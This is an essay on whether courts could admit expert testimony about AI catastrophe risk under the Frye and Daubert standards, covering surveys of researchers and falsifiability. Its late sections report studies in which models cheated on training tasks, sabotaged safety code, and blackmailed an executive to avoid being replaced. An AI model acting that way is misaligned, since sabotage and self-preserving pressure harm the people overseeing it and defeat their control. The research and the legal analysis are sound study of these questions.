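METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI among the returning developers and 4 per cent less among the new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect.

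METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred more people. Without a trustworthy measurement of the speed-up, the second trial cannot show whether developers have become better at judging it.

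A programmer who wanted to testify from experience that AI tools save a fifth of the time on a job would therefore have trouble meeting the committee's first requirement, which is to explain how the experience leads to that figure. Records of similar tasks done with and without AI would help the programmer explain it, but a strong impression of having worked faster would not.

### People who work inside AI companies

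Employees of AI companies may have seen models before release, unpublished test results, failed experiments and managers' reactions to warnings. They can describe much of this in court as ordinary witnesses. For example, an employee can testify that they saw a model delete a file during a test. Courts also allow some opinions from ordinary witnesses whose position in a business has given them particular knowledge of it. But the employee would have to qualify as an expert to explain why the model deleted the file or to predict what later models will do.

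Insiders usually have to testify for a court to consider their accounts. Musk's lawyers wanted to use a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about why he had left the company. Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded the posts as hearsay and found them irrelevant to the other purpose Musk's side had suggested.

Insiders may also have a personal stake in what they say. Employees who own shares gain if investors believe the company's models are powerful, and may lose if regulators decide they are dangerous. Someone who has left to warn the public may have a reputation, or a new job, that depends on the danger being real. Courts generally let the jury decide how much weight to give testimony from people with such motives. In 2010 the First Circuit held that a trial judge was wrong to exclude an expert for favouring plaintiffs in medical cases. Gonzalez Rogers likewise let OpenAI raise Musk's ownership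 of a rival AI company at trial, because his credibility and possible financial incentives were directly at issue. But a judge screening an expert may consider the expert's honesty where it affects the method, for example if there is a dispute over whether the expert looked at the data.

### When experience is the best evidence available

Practitioners can reasonably reply to these doubts that a young field can't have decades of controlled studies behind it, and that ignoring the people who work in it may mean ignoring those who know most. In *Kumho* the Court accepted that a claim might lack peer review because no scientist had taken an interest in that application. METR relied partly on conversations with developers when it concluded that AI tools probably help them more now than in early 2025, even though it warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable.

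Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. Researchers questioned them about specific incidents and identified the cues they were using. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, and some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, so it would have been a mistake to wait for a journal article before believing the nurses. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to train new staff.

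Engineers may have similar knowledge of current AI systems, and a court could admit it if they explained it as carefully. But the nurses had learned from seeing which infants became ill, and other people could check their cues against new cases. Researchers who make predictions about controlling superhuman AI do not yet have such outcomes to learn from or test their predictions against. Experienced researchers' opinions may still be the best evidence available on that question, but they would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements.

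## Finding the field whose acceptance counts, and the cost to new ideas

When experience alone can't support an opinion, a witness may be able to show that other specialists accept the approach behind it. In states that follow *Frye*, this acceptance decides admissibility, and under *Daubert* it is one of the five factors. A judge must first decide what the field has to accept and who belongs to it. For claims about AI, these two choices can determine the result.

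### What the field has to accept

The *Frye* court was concerned with the principle an expert reasons from. Cheng (2022) notes in *The Consensus Rule* that courts have traditionally applied the *Frye* test to techniques and methods. An epidemiologist can therefore report a surprising result if other epidemiologists accept the kind of study that produced it. In New York, the proponent must show a consensus that the method is reliable, which takes more than "some support" but does not require scientists to be unanimous.

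If the field had to accept the conclusion as well, hardly anyone could give a court a probability of AI catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, puts it at effectively zero. The rule would exclude both estimates because neither is generally accepted.

A test of methods still requires the witness to have a method, although it looks easier to pass. Researchers call their personal estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe P(doom), and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that there is no standard way to calculate it. Each estimate reflects one person's views on things like how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to control. People also define the outcome differently, with some counting only extinction and others including the collapse of civilisation.

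Whether a method counts as accepted also depends on how broadly lawyers describe it. Nobody objects to "reasoning from the evidence about AI systems", but that acceptance doesn't help a judge assess a particular forecast. If they describe the method as one researcher's model of how AI might seize power, perhaps only a few people have ever examined it.

### DNA software endorsed by its makers

Both choices came up in the New York Court of Appeals' *People v Williams* (2020). After a fatal shooting in the Bronx in 2008, police found the gun in a wall cavity in an apartment where a former girlfriend of the defendant, Cadman Williams, had lived. The gun carried DNA from at least two people. Standard testing could not link any of it to Williams, so the city's medical examiner's office used two newer techniques.

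The first, low copy number testing, puts a tiny DNA sample through 31 copying cycles instead of the usual 28 to produce enough material to analyse. The office then ran the results through its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, which compares how likely a DNA mixture is if the suspect contributed to it with how likely it is if only strangers did. By its calculation, the mixture was millions of times more likely if Williams had contributed.

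Williams asked the trial judge to exclude this evidence or at least hold a hearing on whether scientists accepted the techniques. He submitted an expert's sworn statement and ten articles and comments criticizing low copy number testing. The title of one, co-written by the prominent DNA scientist Bruce Budowle, said that the technique had not yet achieved "general acceptance". The judge refused to hold a hearing.

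Prosecutors had described the techniques broadly, saying that low copy number testing was ordinary DNA testing, over 25 years old, applied to smaller samples, and that the program merely performed accepted mathematics. Williams's expert replied that the additional cycles could produce inaccurate profiles. With so little DNA, parts of a person's profile may be missing and stray fragments may appear. The appeals court agreed that the techniques needed scrutiny of their own. It said the evidence would probably have been admissible without a hearing if the only question had been whether scientists accepted the program's individual formulas.

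The trial judge had also treated a state DNA subcommittee's approval as proof that the scientific community accepted the program. Some of the reviewers worked for the office that had created the program, and the office had not shared the software, so outside scientists could not check it. The appeals court wrote that "the sole developer and the sole user are the same", and called this "an invitation to bias". The approval could count as evidence, but the court wanted support from people "with no professional interest in its acceptance".

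The prosecutors also pointed out that New York trial courts had admitted low copy number evidence 140 times, but the appeals court held that repeating a questionable decision does not make it sounder. The trial judge had relied on about ten decisions, all of which went back to a single 2010 ruling, and that ruling had relied heavily on the medical examiner's own support for its process.

The court concluded that the trial judge should have held a hearing, but upheld the conviction because the other evidence, including video and an eyewitness, was overwhelming. The blog post *the new york court of appeals returns* (2022) points out that the court did not hold that the program's results were inadmissible. The ruling still affected a later case, described in New York Appellate Digest (2020), in which a trial judge had admitted results from the same program without a hearing. The appeals judges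 found that this error was not harmless, and the defendant won a new trial.

Chief Judge Janet DiFiore agreed that Williams should have had a hearing but thought her colleagues had been unfair to the reviewers. The legislature had set up the commission that oversaw forensic laboratories, its DNA subcommittee was highly qualified, and the medical examiner's office had followed national guidelines. Her narrower doubt was about one sample that contained only 17.2 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, because the prosecution's papers suggested that the office had validated its procedures for such mixtures only down to 25 picograms.

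Two years later she wrote the New York Court of Appeals' opinion in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), about another DNA program, TrueAllele. This time the trial judge had held a hearing and found that the relevant scientists generally accepted the program's approach, and the appeals court upheld the finding.

### Who belongs to the field

If a court draws the field narrowly, the people who use a method can certify it themselves. This happened with bite-mark comparison and several other forensic methods, which practitioners accepted long before outsiders questioned them. An AI company could similarly invent a test for dangerous capabilities, keep its details secret and cite its own advisers' approval. After *Williams*, a New York judge would have good reason to hold a hearing.

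If a court defines the field broadly, outsiders can veto a method they may not understand. Cheng gives the example of a 1989 article by professors of law and psychology that attacked handwriting analysis. He thinks history has proved the professors right, but also that outside critics can miss practical matters that people in the field know.

The compromise in *Williams* is to ask people who understand the method but don't depend on it. Such people are hard to find for testimony about AI catastrophe. Employees of AI companies have money at stake, and AI safety researchers have built careers on the idea that the danger is serious. Academics in machine learning may seem more neutral, but their ability to win grants and attract students depends partly on the field's reputation.

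The right community also depends on the claim. Machine-learning researchers are the obvious people to ask whether training could give an AI system a drive to preserve itself. But they have no special authority if the witness's method is to collect and combine experts' probabilities. Risk analysts who have studied such methods for nuclear accidents or floods know more about how those methods go wrong. Forecasters could help too, though their tournament records come mostly from questions that resolve within a few years. A full argument that AI poses a catastrophic risk may need support from all of these groups, each for a different step.

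### What surveys of AI researchers show

Machine-learning authors are the largest of these groups. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, received survey responses from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those it contacted. Roughly 40 per cent of respondents saw more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025).

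The answers depended on the wording. Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. A lawyer could cite this inconsistency to argue that the respondents had no settled method for reaching their numbers.

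Field's own survey was much smaller but covered the reasons for people's views. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. The AI safety researchers came mainly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This table gives each group's average rating for each statement. The last column gives the share of all respondents who agreed.

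| Statement in Field's survey | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | All who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | 51% |
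| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |

A court that counted only safety researchers would find strong agreement that the risks are not overstated, while one that counted academics or people in industry would find opinion leaning slightly toward the view that they are. Yet all three groups thought that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and they differed much less over whether advanced AI would develop drives of its own.

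The safety researchers' figures deserve little weight by themselves. All nine of their averages in the survey match a whole number divided by seven, so they probably come from only seven people. Field's response rate of 10 per cent is a problem for the whole survey, because people with strong views about AI risk may have been more likely to reply. By comparison, McCormick's 1927 poll on lie detectors drew answers from about 43 per cent of the psychologists he asked.

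Field also asked how well people knew the ideas behind the warnings. One is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it, as had 70 per cent of academics. The people least worried about catastrophe tended to know least about such ideas.

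This might mean that the sceptics would worry more if they read the arguments, or equally that people who already worry are the ones who read them. Either way, a lawyer defending a catastrophe claim could argue that many machine-learning authors had not studied the question and should not count. The other side could reply that safety researchers knew somewhat less about established machine-learning concepts. But unlike the scientists who could not examine New York's DNA software, AI researchers can read the arguments about catastrophe, which are public.

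### How the proposition changes the answer

Evans (2022), a sociologist at Cardiff University, points out in a reply to Cheng, also called *The Consensus Rule*, that scientists agree more on modest claims, such as that two things are correlated, than on bold ones, such as that one causes the other. The same community can therefore seem united or divided, depending on the claim. Russell's excluded opinion that AI's risks could become catastrophic was modest in this sense. Many more researchers would probably accept it than would accept a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe, let alone 99 per cent.

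Making a claim more modest may mean it no longer helps the jury. A jury deciding whether a company took reasonable care learns little from hearing that a disaster is possible, since almost every industry could cause one.

The statement that attracted most agreement in Field's survey has another weakness as evidence, because it says what researchers *should* be concerned about, which is partly a judgement about priorities. The same problem affects the 2023 declaration that Altman and Russell signed, which called the risk of extinction a global priority. A person could endorse either one while thinking extinction very unlikely, because so much is at stake. These endorsements show that many experts take the danger seriously, but not that they accept any particular estimate of the risk.

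Opinion can also change quickly, and Field warns that surveys only a few years old may no longer be valid. New York courts judge general acceptance by the state of scientific knowledge at the time of the ruling, so a lawyer offering either survey now would have to explain why it still represents the field after several years of rapid progress in AI.

A witness testifying about AI catastrophe would have an easier time on this point in federal court. When the Ninth Circuit reconsidered the Bendectin case, it said that experts who had not done their research independently of the lawsuit could point to an objective source, such as a journal article. According to the National Academies chapter, the source had to show that they had followed the scientific method as practised by at least "a recognized minority of scientists in their field". AI safety researchers could plausibly be such a minority.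 The witness would still need to identify a method those researchers use and explain how it led to the opinion.

### What waiting for acceptance costs

Any test based on general acceptance favours established ideas, because even a new technique that works starts without supporters. Cheng quotes a Florida judge who objected in a 1968 homicide case that "society need not tolerate homicide until there develops a body of medical literature" about the particular poison. Under such a test, a murderer could escape conviction by using a drug that nobody had studied.

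In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court had similar concerns about innovation. It called the general acceptance standard "austere" and recognised that well-grounded new theories may not have been published in journals yet. The Court made acceptance only one factor, so testimony based on a sound technique could be admitted without it.

The test can also delay good evidence that is no longer very new. It did so in the Washington case about PCBs in a school, until the state's supreme court intervened. Other mistakes of this kind are hard to find, because an excluded technique may disappear from the record before anyone learns whether it was right.

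How much the test holds back new ideas depends partly on whether the field must accept an expert's conclusions or only the methods behind them. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for their work showing that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, a claim doctors had dismissed for years. Few specialists would have accepted that conclusion in the early 1980s, but Marshall and Warren had used familiar methods, such as examining tissue under a microscope and growing bacteria in a laboratory. A court that considered only methods might have let them testify. A researcher who warned of AI catastrophe based on standard experiments would be in a similar position, at least for the part of the warning that the experiments supported.

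The general acceptance test has also kept out bad evidence. The classic example is the lie detector in *Frye*, though later scientific findings on the polygraph were mixed. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident could detect lies well above chance but well below perfection, and that they were too inaccurate for screening government employees. The *Frye* court therefore excluded evidence that may have had a little value but that jurors could easily have taken as proof.

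Bendectin is a harder example for critics of *Frye* to use. As research on the drug matured, scientists reached a consensus against the plaintiffs' claim, so the old test had led the trial court to what now looks like the right result.

### Cheng's case for deferring to experts

Cheng thinks the Supreme Court chose the wrong solution in *Daubert*. He starts from a problem the judge Learned Hand described in 1901: courts call experts because jurors do not understand the subject, then ask those jurors to decide which expert is right. *Daubert* put judges in the same position. Cheng argues that expertise takes years of immersion and that no handbook or short course can teach judges or jurors enough for a trial.

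Jurors can't work out whether a drug causes a disease, but they may be able to find out whether scientists believe it does. Cheng therefore proposes a new Rule 702A, which would require jurors to treat a specialised fact as established if the relevant scientific community believed it. He does not require unanimity. He counts a view as the consensus if even reasonable experts who disagree with it would admit that it represents their community.

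The proposal resembles *Frye*, but under *Frye* a judge asks whether a method is accepted and then leaves the jury free to ignore the experts. Cheng would have jurors identify the experts' consensus on the fact itself and follow it. If there were no consensus, the jury would decide the question much as it does now, whereas under *Frye* disagreement among scientists can keep one side's evidence out. If the field had divided into schools of thought, jurors should choose one rather than invent their own theory.

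One of Cheng's best arguments is that each side looks for a witness who strongly supports its case, so a field split 95 to 5 can look evenly divided in court. Asking what the whole community thinks corrects for this. It also lets jurors benefit from scientists' judgement of all the evidence together, whereas judges applying *Daubert* often examine studies one at a time.

Cheng admits that his rule is conservative but defends it because he thinks most mavericks, unlike Marshall and Warren, turn out to be wrong, and juries are poor judges of which ones are right. Doctors had years to argue about ulcers, but a jury might have only two weeks. He also opposes an exception for cases where the consensus looks obviously mistaken. In studies of predicting dangerousness, simple statistical formulas were more accurate than clinicians' judgement, and letting clinicians override the formulas made the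 predictions worse. Jurors would probably be even worse at spotting real exceptions. He accepts that under his rule courts would have ignored the 1989 attack on handwriting analysis until the criticism had spread among scientists.

American law already defers to experts in some areas. In medical malpractice cases, jurors have traditionally asked whether the doctor followed the profession's customs, not whether they would have acted differently. In paternity cases, several juries, including one in a case against Charlie Chaplin, found men to be fathers despite blood tests that ruled them out. Some states then adopted a law making the tests decisive when all the experts agreed that a man was not the father.

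### Why consensus is hard to find

Evans accepts that courts should defer to an expert consensus but doubts that jurors can identify one. Two communities may hold firm but contradictory views, as fingerprint examiners and their academic critics do about how reliable fingerprint identification is. Jurors would then have to choose between them, which takes some knowledge of how the fields work. People with long practical experience might have a claim to be heard alongside the scientists.

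In *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024) later proposed an alternative in which a judge would hold a hearing before trial and witnesses would report what their field believes. If the judge found a consensus, the jury would have to follow it. If not, *Daubert* would apply as it does today. They expect judges to do better than jurors because judges would hear many such disputes and learn from them. But judges would need to find out when they were wrong, and they would rarely learn that from a trial.

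Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer, objects that under Cheng's rule parties would argue endlessly about which community is relevant, for example whether cardiologists or epidemiologists should decide if a drug causes heart attacks. Caudill and colleagues reply that these arguments would be no more endless than arguments about the science. Schachtman also fears that scientific questions in court would be decided by partisan experts' informal polls.

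Schachtman's *Consenus is Not Science* gives a good example of how easily someone can misreport a consensus. Cheng had cited a 2016 statement from the American Statistical Association to show that statisticians had concluded the usual threshold for statistical significance did more harm than good. Schachtman responds that the statement contains no such conclusion and that a committee of leading statisticians made this clear in 2021. If Cheng, a careful scholar with a doctorate in statistics, can get into a dispute over what statisticians believe, jurors will sometimes struggle too.

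For AI catastrophe, Cheng's rule would probably change little. Field found two clusters of opinion, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an agent people may not be able to control. With researchers divided, the question would go back to the jury. The point they agree on most, that they should be concerned, would also be excluded, at least as far as it is a value judgement, because Cheng leaves those to the jury.

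### Whether the choice of test changes outcomes

The debate between *Frye* and *Daubert* matters less if judges reach the same results under either. In 2005 Cheng and Albert Yoon, another law professor, tested this by looking at lawyers' behaviour. Defendants in injury suits can sometimes move a case from state court to federal court, where *Daubert* applies. If they thought *Daubert* was stricter, they should have moved cases more often in states that still used *Frye*. Cheng and Yoon found no evidence that a state's choice of test made a difference. They suggested that *Daubert* had mainly made judges everywhere more alert to bad science.

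Their method measured what defence lawyers expected, which may differ from what judges did, and it left out criminal trials. In his 2022 article, Cheng argues that judges apply *Daubert* strictly to people suing companies but loosely to prosecutors' forensic experts. He also cites research by Eric Helland suggesting that a judge's political and demographic background significantly affects these rulings.

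Judges can differ just as much under *Frye*. About ten New York trial judges had allowed low copy number evidence by 2015. That year, after a long hearing, a Brooklyn judge ruled that neither the technique nor the medical examiner's software was generally accepted. In a later opinion published by FindLaw, he recalled telling the medical examiner's office that it must continue its work "if they are to persuade".

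## Asking whether the claim can be tested

Under *Daubert*, testimony that few specialists accept can still reach a jury, so judges need other ways to assess it. The Supreme Court put testing first. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, Justice Blackmun (1993) wrote that a key question would ordinarily be whether a theory or technique "can be (and has been) tested". These are two questions, since a claim may be testable even if nobody has tested it yet. A catastrophe claim combines several claims. Researchers have tested some of them and could test others, but at least one cannot be tested in advance.

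### What the Court took from Popper and Hempel

Blackmun quoted three writers to explain what he meant by testing. Michael Green, a law professor, had written that scientists generate hypotheses and test them "to see if they can be falsified". The philosopher Carl Hempel required the statements in a scientific explanation to be "capable of empirical test". Karl Popper had made falsifiability "the criterion of the scientific status of a theory".

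A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, so a true claim can be falsifiable. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would refute it, although no number of white swans could prove it. "Tomorrow it will either rain or stay dry" is unfalsifiable because it fits any weather.

Popper had the idea in Vienna around 1919, after losing his teenage faith in Marxism. He admired Einstein, whose theory of gravity predicted how far the sun would bend starlight during an eclipse. A different measurement would have counted against the theory. According to the philosopher Susan Haack (2010), in *Federal Philosophy of Science*, Popper criticized Marxists for reinterpreting Marx's theory to fit the facts after its predictions failed. So for Popper, whether a theory was scientific depended partly on how its supporters reacted when a prediction failed.

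### Why Haack thinks the Court misread Popper

Haack calls it "downright bizarre" for a court looking for reliable testimony to turn to Popper. Blackmun quoted Popper and Hempel together as if they agreed, but they disagreed about what a test can do. Hempel thought evidence could count for or against a theory. Popper thought it could only count against one, because he saw no justification for reasoning from past cases to future ones. "Testable" therefore meant "open to refutation" for Popper and "open to confirmation or refutation" for Hempel.

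Popper therefore had no account of reliability, and a judge who followed him strictly could never find any expert's theory reliable. Popper called a theory "corroborated" if it had survived severe tests, but insisted that this was a report on the past that "says nothing whatever about future performance". He also urged scientists to propose bold theories, which are improbable because they claim so much, whereas Blackmun wrote later in the same opinion that "conjectures that are probably wrong are of little use" in reaching a legal judgment.

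Haack traces the mistake to the material in front of the justices. The American Medical Association's brief cited Popper while arguing that scientists generally accept a repeatedly corroborated hypothesis as valid. Green's article suggested that people may accept a hypothesis as true, at least conditionally, if it keeps surviving attempts to falsify it. Haack asked Green in 2009 whether he had read Popper or relied on another law professor's summary, and Green replied that it was too long ago to remember. Popper was partly to blame, since he had used the word "confirmation" for a time, including in the essay Blackmun quoted.

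Her other objection doesn't depend on whether the Court understood Popper. Blackmun treated "scientific" as though it meant "reliable", but as Haack (2005) wrote in *Trial and error*, "not all, and not only, scientific evidence is reliable". Plenty of scientific work is bad, and a mechanic or a perfume tester can be reliable without doing science. The Court dealt with part of this problem in *Kumho*, where it based the reliability requirement on the rule's word "knowledge" instead of "scientific".

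*United States v. Bonds*, decided shortly after *Daubert*, shows how badly a court can misapply the testing factor. The defendants had evidence that the FBI laboratory's DNA identifications were unreliable. The court reasoned that by offering this evidence, they had conceded that the FBI's methods could be tested. It counted this in favor of the identifications and admitted them, even though the defendants argued that the methods had failed testing.

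### Why a failed prediction may not refute a theory

Falsification is also harder in practice than the swan example suggests. To get a prediction from a theory, scientists nearly always have to add other assumptions, for instance about their instruments. If the prediction fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong rather than the theory. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine thesis, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine.

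Goodstein (2011), in *How Science Works*, a chapter of the previous edition of the federal judges' manual, illustrated the point with Pluto. The outer planets did not quite follow the orbits that Newton's laws predicted, so astronomers looked for an unseen body pulling on them and found Pluto. Neptune would have been a better example, because Pluto turned out to be far too light to have that effect. Astronomers used irregularities in Uranus's orbit to calculate where Neptune should be, and in 1846 they found it close to that position. When Mercury's orbit also departed from the predictions, some astronomers proposed another hidden planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist. This time the error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's theory explained the orbit.

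Popper knew that scientists could always protect a theory by changing some other assumption. He told them not to make changes whose only purpose was to save the theory, though he later accepted that somebody has to defend a theory for a while or scientists would abandon it too easily. A judge can ask whether anyone has checked the protective assumption separately. For example, when astronomers explained Uranus's unexpected orbit by assuming there was another planet, they could check by pointing a telescope at the place where that planet, Neptune, ought to be.

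The philosopher Larry Laudan thought the search for a line between science and non-science was a mistake. In 1982 a federal judge in Arkansas struck down a law requiring schools to give creation science equal time with evolution, partly because creation science was unfalsifiable. Laudan agreed that it didn't belong in science lessons but objected to the reasoning. Creationists made testable claims, such as that the Earth is a few thousand years old, and scientists had tested those claims and found them false, so by Popper's criterion the claims were scientific. In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), Laudan argued that every proposed criterion had let in obvious nonsense or shut out respectable science, and that the activities people call science are too varied to share one distinguishing feature. Popper's own difficulties with evolution support Laudan's view. According to Haack,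 Popper once classed evolution as a "metaphysical research programme" and later decided that natural selection was testable.

Laudan preferred to ask how well the evidence supports a particular claim. If he was right, lawyers would waste their time arguing over whether AI safety research is a real science.

### The case for keeping the question

A judge has to rule on a witness by a certain date and can't wait for philosophers to agree. Courts also cite authorities to show that they have not invented an idea, and Blackmun may have cited Popper and Hempel for little more than that.

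Even someone with no theory of science can usefully ask what result would have shown the expert to be wrong. Dennis Carlson's two-out-of-four rule for tyres, for example, would have been easy to test by giving him worn tyres with known histories and counting how often he picked out the abused ones. If an expert can't name any result that would count against an opinion, the judge has an important reason to doubt it.

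Haack ends up fairly close to this position. She thinks many judges have misread Popper in a helpful way, by assuming that a theory becomes more trustworthy as it passes tests. She treats success under rigorous testing as evidence of reliability, and a lack of testing as a sign that the investigation was less thorough or honest than it should have been. The right type of test depends on the subject, and she thinks there can't be a formula for judges to follow.

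An expert's rivals can do much of the testing. Goodstein doubts that scientists spend years building a theory in order to attack it, and he knows of no Nobel Prize for falsifying one's own theory, but he points out that a competitor will be happy to attack it. The National Academies' *How Science Works* (2025), now the chapter of that name in the judges' manual, also stresses outside scrutiny and tells judges that there is no single scientific method. It adds that testimony may be admissible when it rests on only one or a few well-conducted tests that the wider field has not yet examined closely. Much of the research on AI misbehaviour is at that stage.

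### What judges made of falsifiability

Chief Justice Rehnquist, joined by Justice Stevens, agreed that *Frye* no longer governed but thought the Court should have stopped there. Large parts of the twenty-two briefs from outsiders discussed scientific method and peer review, which he considered "far afield from the expertise of judges". He objected that the majority had given general advice without applying it to any testimony. He was "at a loss to know what is meant" by making a theory's scientific status depend on its falsifiability, and suspected that some federal judges would be too. He accepted that Rule 702 gave judges some gatekeeping responsibility, but did not think it required them to become "amateur scientists".

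*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) found that his suspicion was justified, at least for state judges. In a representative national sample of 400, only 5 per cent clearly understood falsifiability and 4 per cent clearly understood error rates. The response rate for the main interview was 71 per cent, so the result is unlikely to come from an unusual group of volunteers. Yet the judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, whichever test their state used.

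The survey is now old, and a judge who can't explain falsifiability may still ask a witness sensible questions about testing. But a judge who doesn't understand the term could make mistakes like the one in *Bonds*. Judges may also rely on other signs, such as reputation. *What Do the Gatekeepers See?*, based on interviews with 41 judges in a state that uses *Frye*, reports that the general reputation of forensic evidence strongly influenced them.

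Federal judges seem to have rarely excluded expert testimony for being untested or untestable. Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002), in *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*, asked judges about their most recent civil trial with an expert witness. In 1998 judges had limited or excluded some expert testimony in 41 per cent of these trials, up from 25 per cent in 1991, before *Daubert*. Their usual reasons were traditional ones: the testimony was irrelevant (47 per cent of the cases with exclusions), the witness was unqualified (42 per cent), or the testimony would not help the jury (40 per cent). They cited insufficient testing in fewer than 8 per cent, and an unfalsifiable theory in less than 2 per cent. About half the judges replied, and the survey missed cases in which a judge had excluded every expert. Still, it suggests that *Daubert* made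 judges stricter without leading many of them to assess the science themselves.

### Which parts of a catastrophe claim are testable

"AI may cause a catastrophe" is unfalsifiable as it stands, because the word "may" makes it compatible with any number of safe years. Changing "may" to "will" and adding a date would solve that problem, but the answer would arrive long after the trial. A witness would do better to divide the claim into parts. A common version of the argument includes these three:

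1. AI systems sometimes pursue goals that their developers did not intend.
2. They do so more often, or more persistently, as they become more capable.
3. If people lost control of a sufficiently capable system, they could not get it back.

Researchers have tested the first part many times. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code and not warning the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions on other subjects, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

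The experiment's comparison groups make it more convincing. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the researchers rewrote the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. The researchers could therefore reject the explanation that insecure code alone was enough to make the model misaligned. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported misaligned answers in as many as 50 per cent of cases.

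A critic could object that no company would deliberately train a model on such data. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about ways of cheating at programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests. In one, it tried 12 per cent of the time to sabotage code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

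In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers, without any special training, as email assistants in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model received information that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs.

All three experiments involved artificial situations, and the Duhem-Quine problem applies to each. A sceptic can explain bad behaviour by saying that the model treated the scenario as fiction and played the expected part, and someone who expects disaster can explain good behaviour by saying that the model recognised the test. A judge should be wary of either explanation if nobody has checked it. Lynch and colleagues began to check by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive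 in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that it was only playing along with a story, but it is not conclusive, because the researchers relied on what the model wrote and did not control what it believed.

These results support the first part of the claim for the models tested, which newer systems have since replaced. A witness would need tests of current models to make the same claim about them, and would still have to justify the inference from such experiments to a catastrophe.

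### More capable systems, and losing control for good

The second part of the claim is testable because companies keep releasing more capable systems, and researchers can give each one the same tests. The evidence I expect a lawyer to cite is mixed.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the Betley team's finding in models with as few as half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Leading models are far larger, so this kind of misbehaviour does not require high capability.

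Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' mistakes were consistent, as they would be if a model were pursuing the wrong goal, or erratic. The longer models spent reasoning, the more erratic their mistakes became. Larger models made more consistent mistakes on easy tasks, but not on hard ones. If this pattern continues, advanced systems may fail more often by accident than by consistently pursuing the wrong goal. Such failures could still be disastrous, but the finding would be a problem for a witness whose opinion depended on AI systems steadily pursuing goals of their own.

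Nobody can test the third part in advance without risking the outcome. Exercises in regaining control of today's models, like researchers' experience with those models, show little about much more capable ones. The claim may still be true, but support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as tests of the assumptions behind it.

Scientists have tested a warning about global harm in this way before. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, a class of industrial chemicals, threatened the ozone layer. As the National Academies recount, they combined other people's measurements with established chemistry, without doing experiments or making new observations. Later experiments suggested that the reactions they described do happen. Other researchers built the idea into models of the atmosphere and collected data to check the models' predictions. Molina and Rowland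 found that some of the measurements they had used were inaccurate, and modellers made corrections. Researchers eventually discovered that the ozone over Antarctica had thinned far more than expected.

People could see that damage while there was still time to act, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Loss of control over AI might also begin with small failures that people could study and correct. But if the third part of the claim is true, nobody could correct the failure that finally confirmed it.

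### Whether reassurance passes the same test

By Popper's standard, "AI systems will stay under human control" is more testable than "AI may cause a catastrophe," because one clear loss of control would refute it. But that loss of control could itself be the catastrophe. A record of safe operation would not prove the claim, since control could still be lost later. On Haack's view, the record would provide some support, depending on how hard people had tried to make the systems fail and how similar those systems were to the ones in question.

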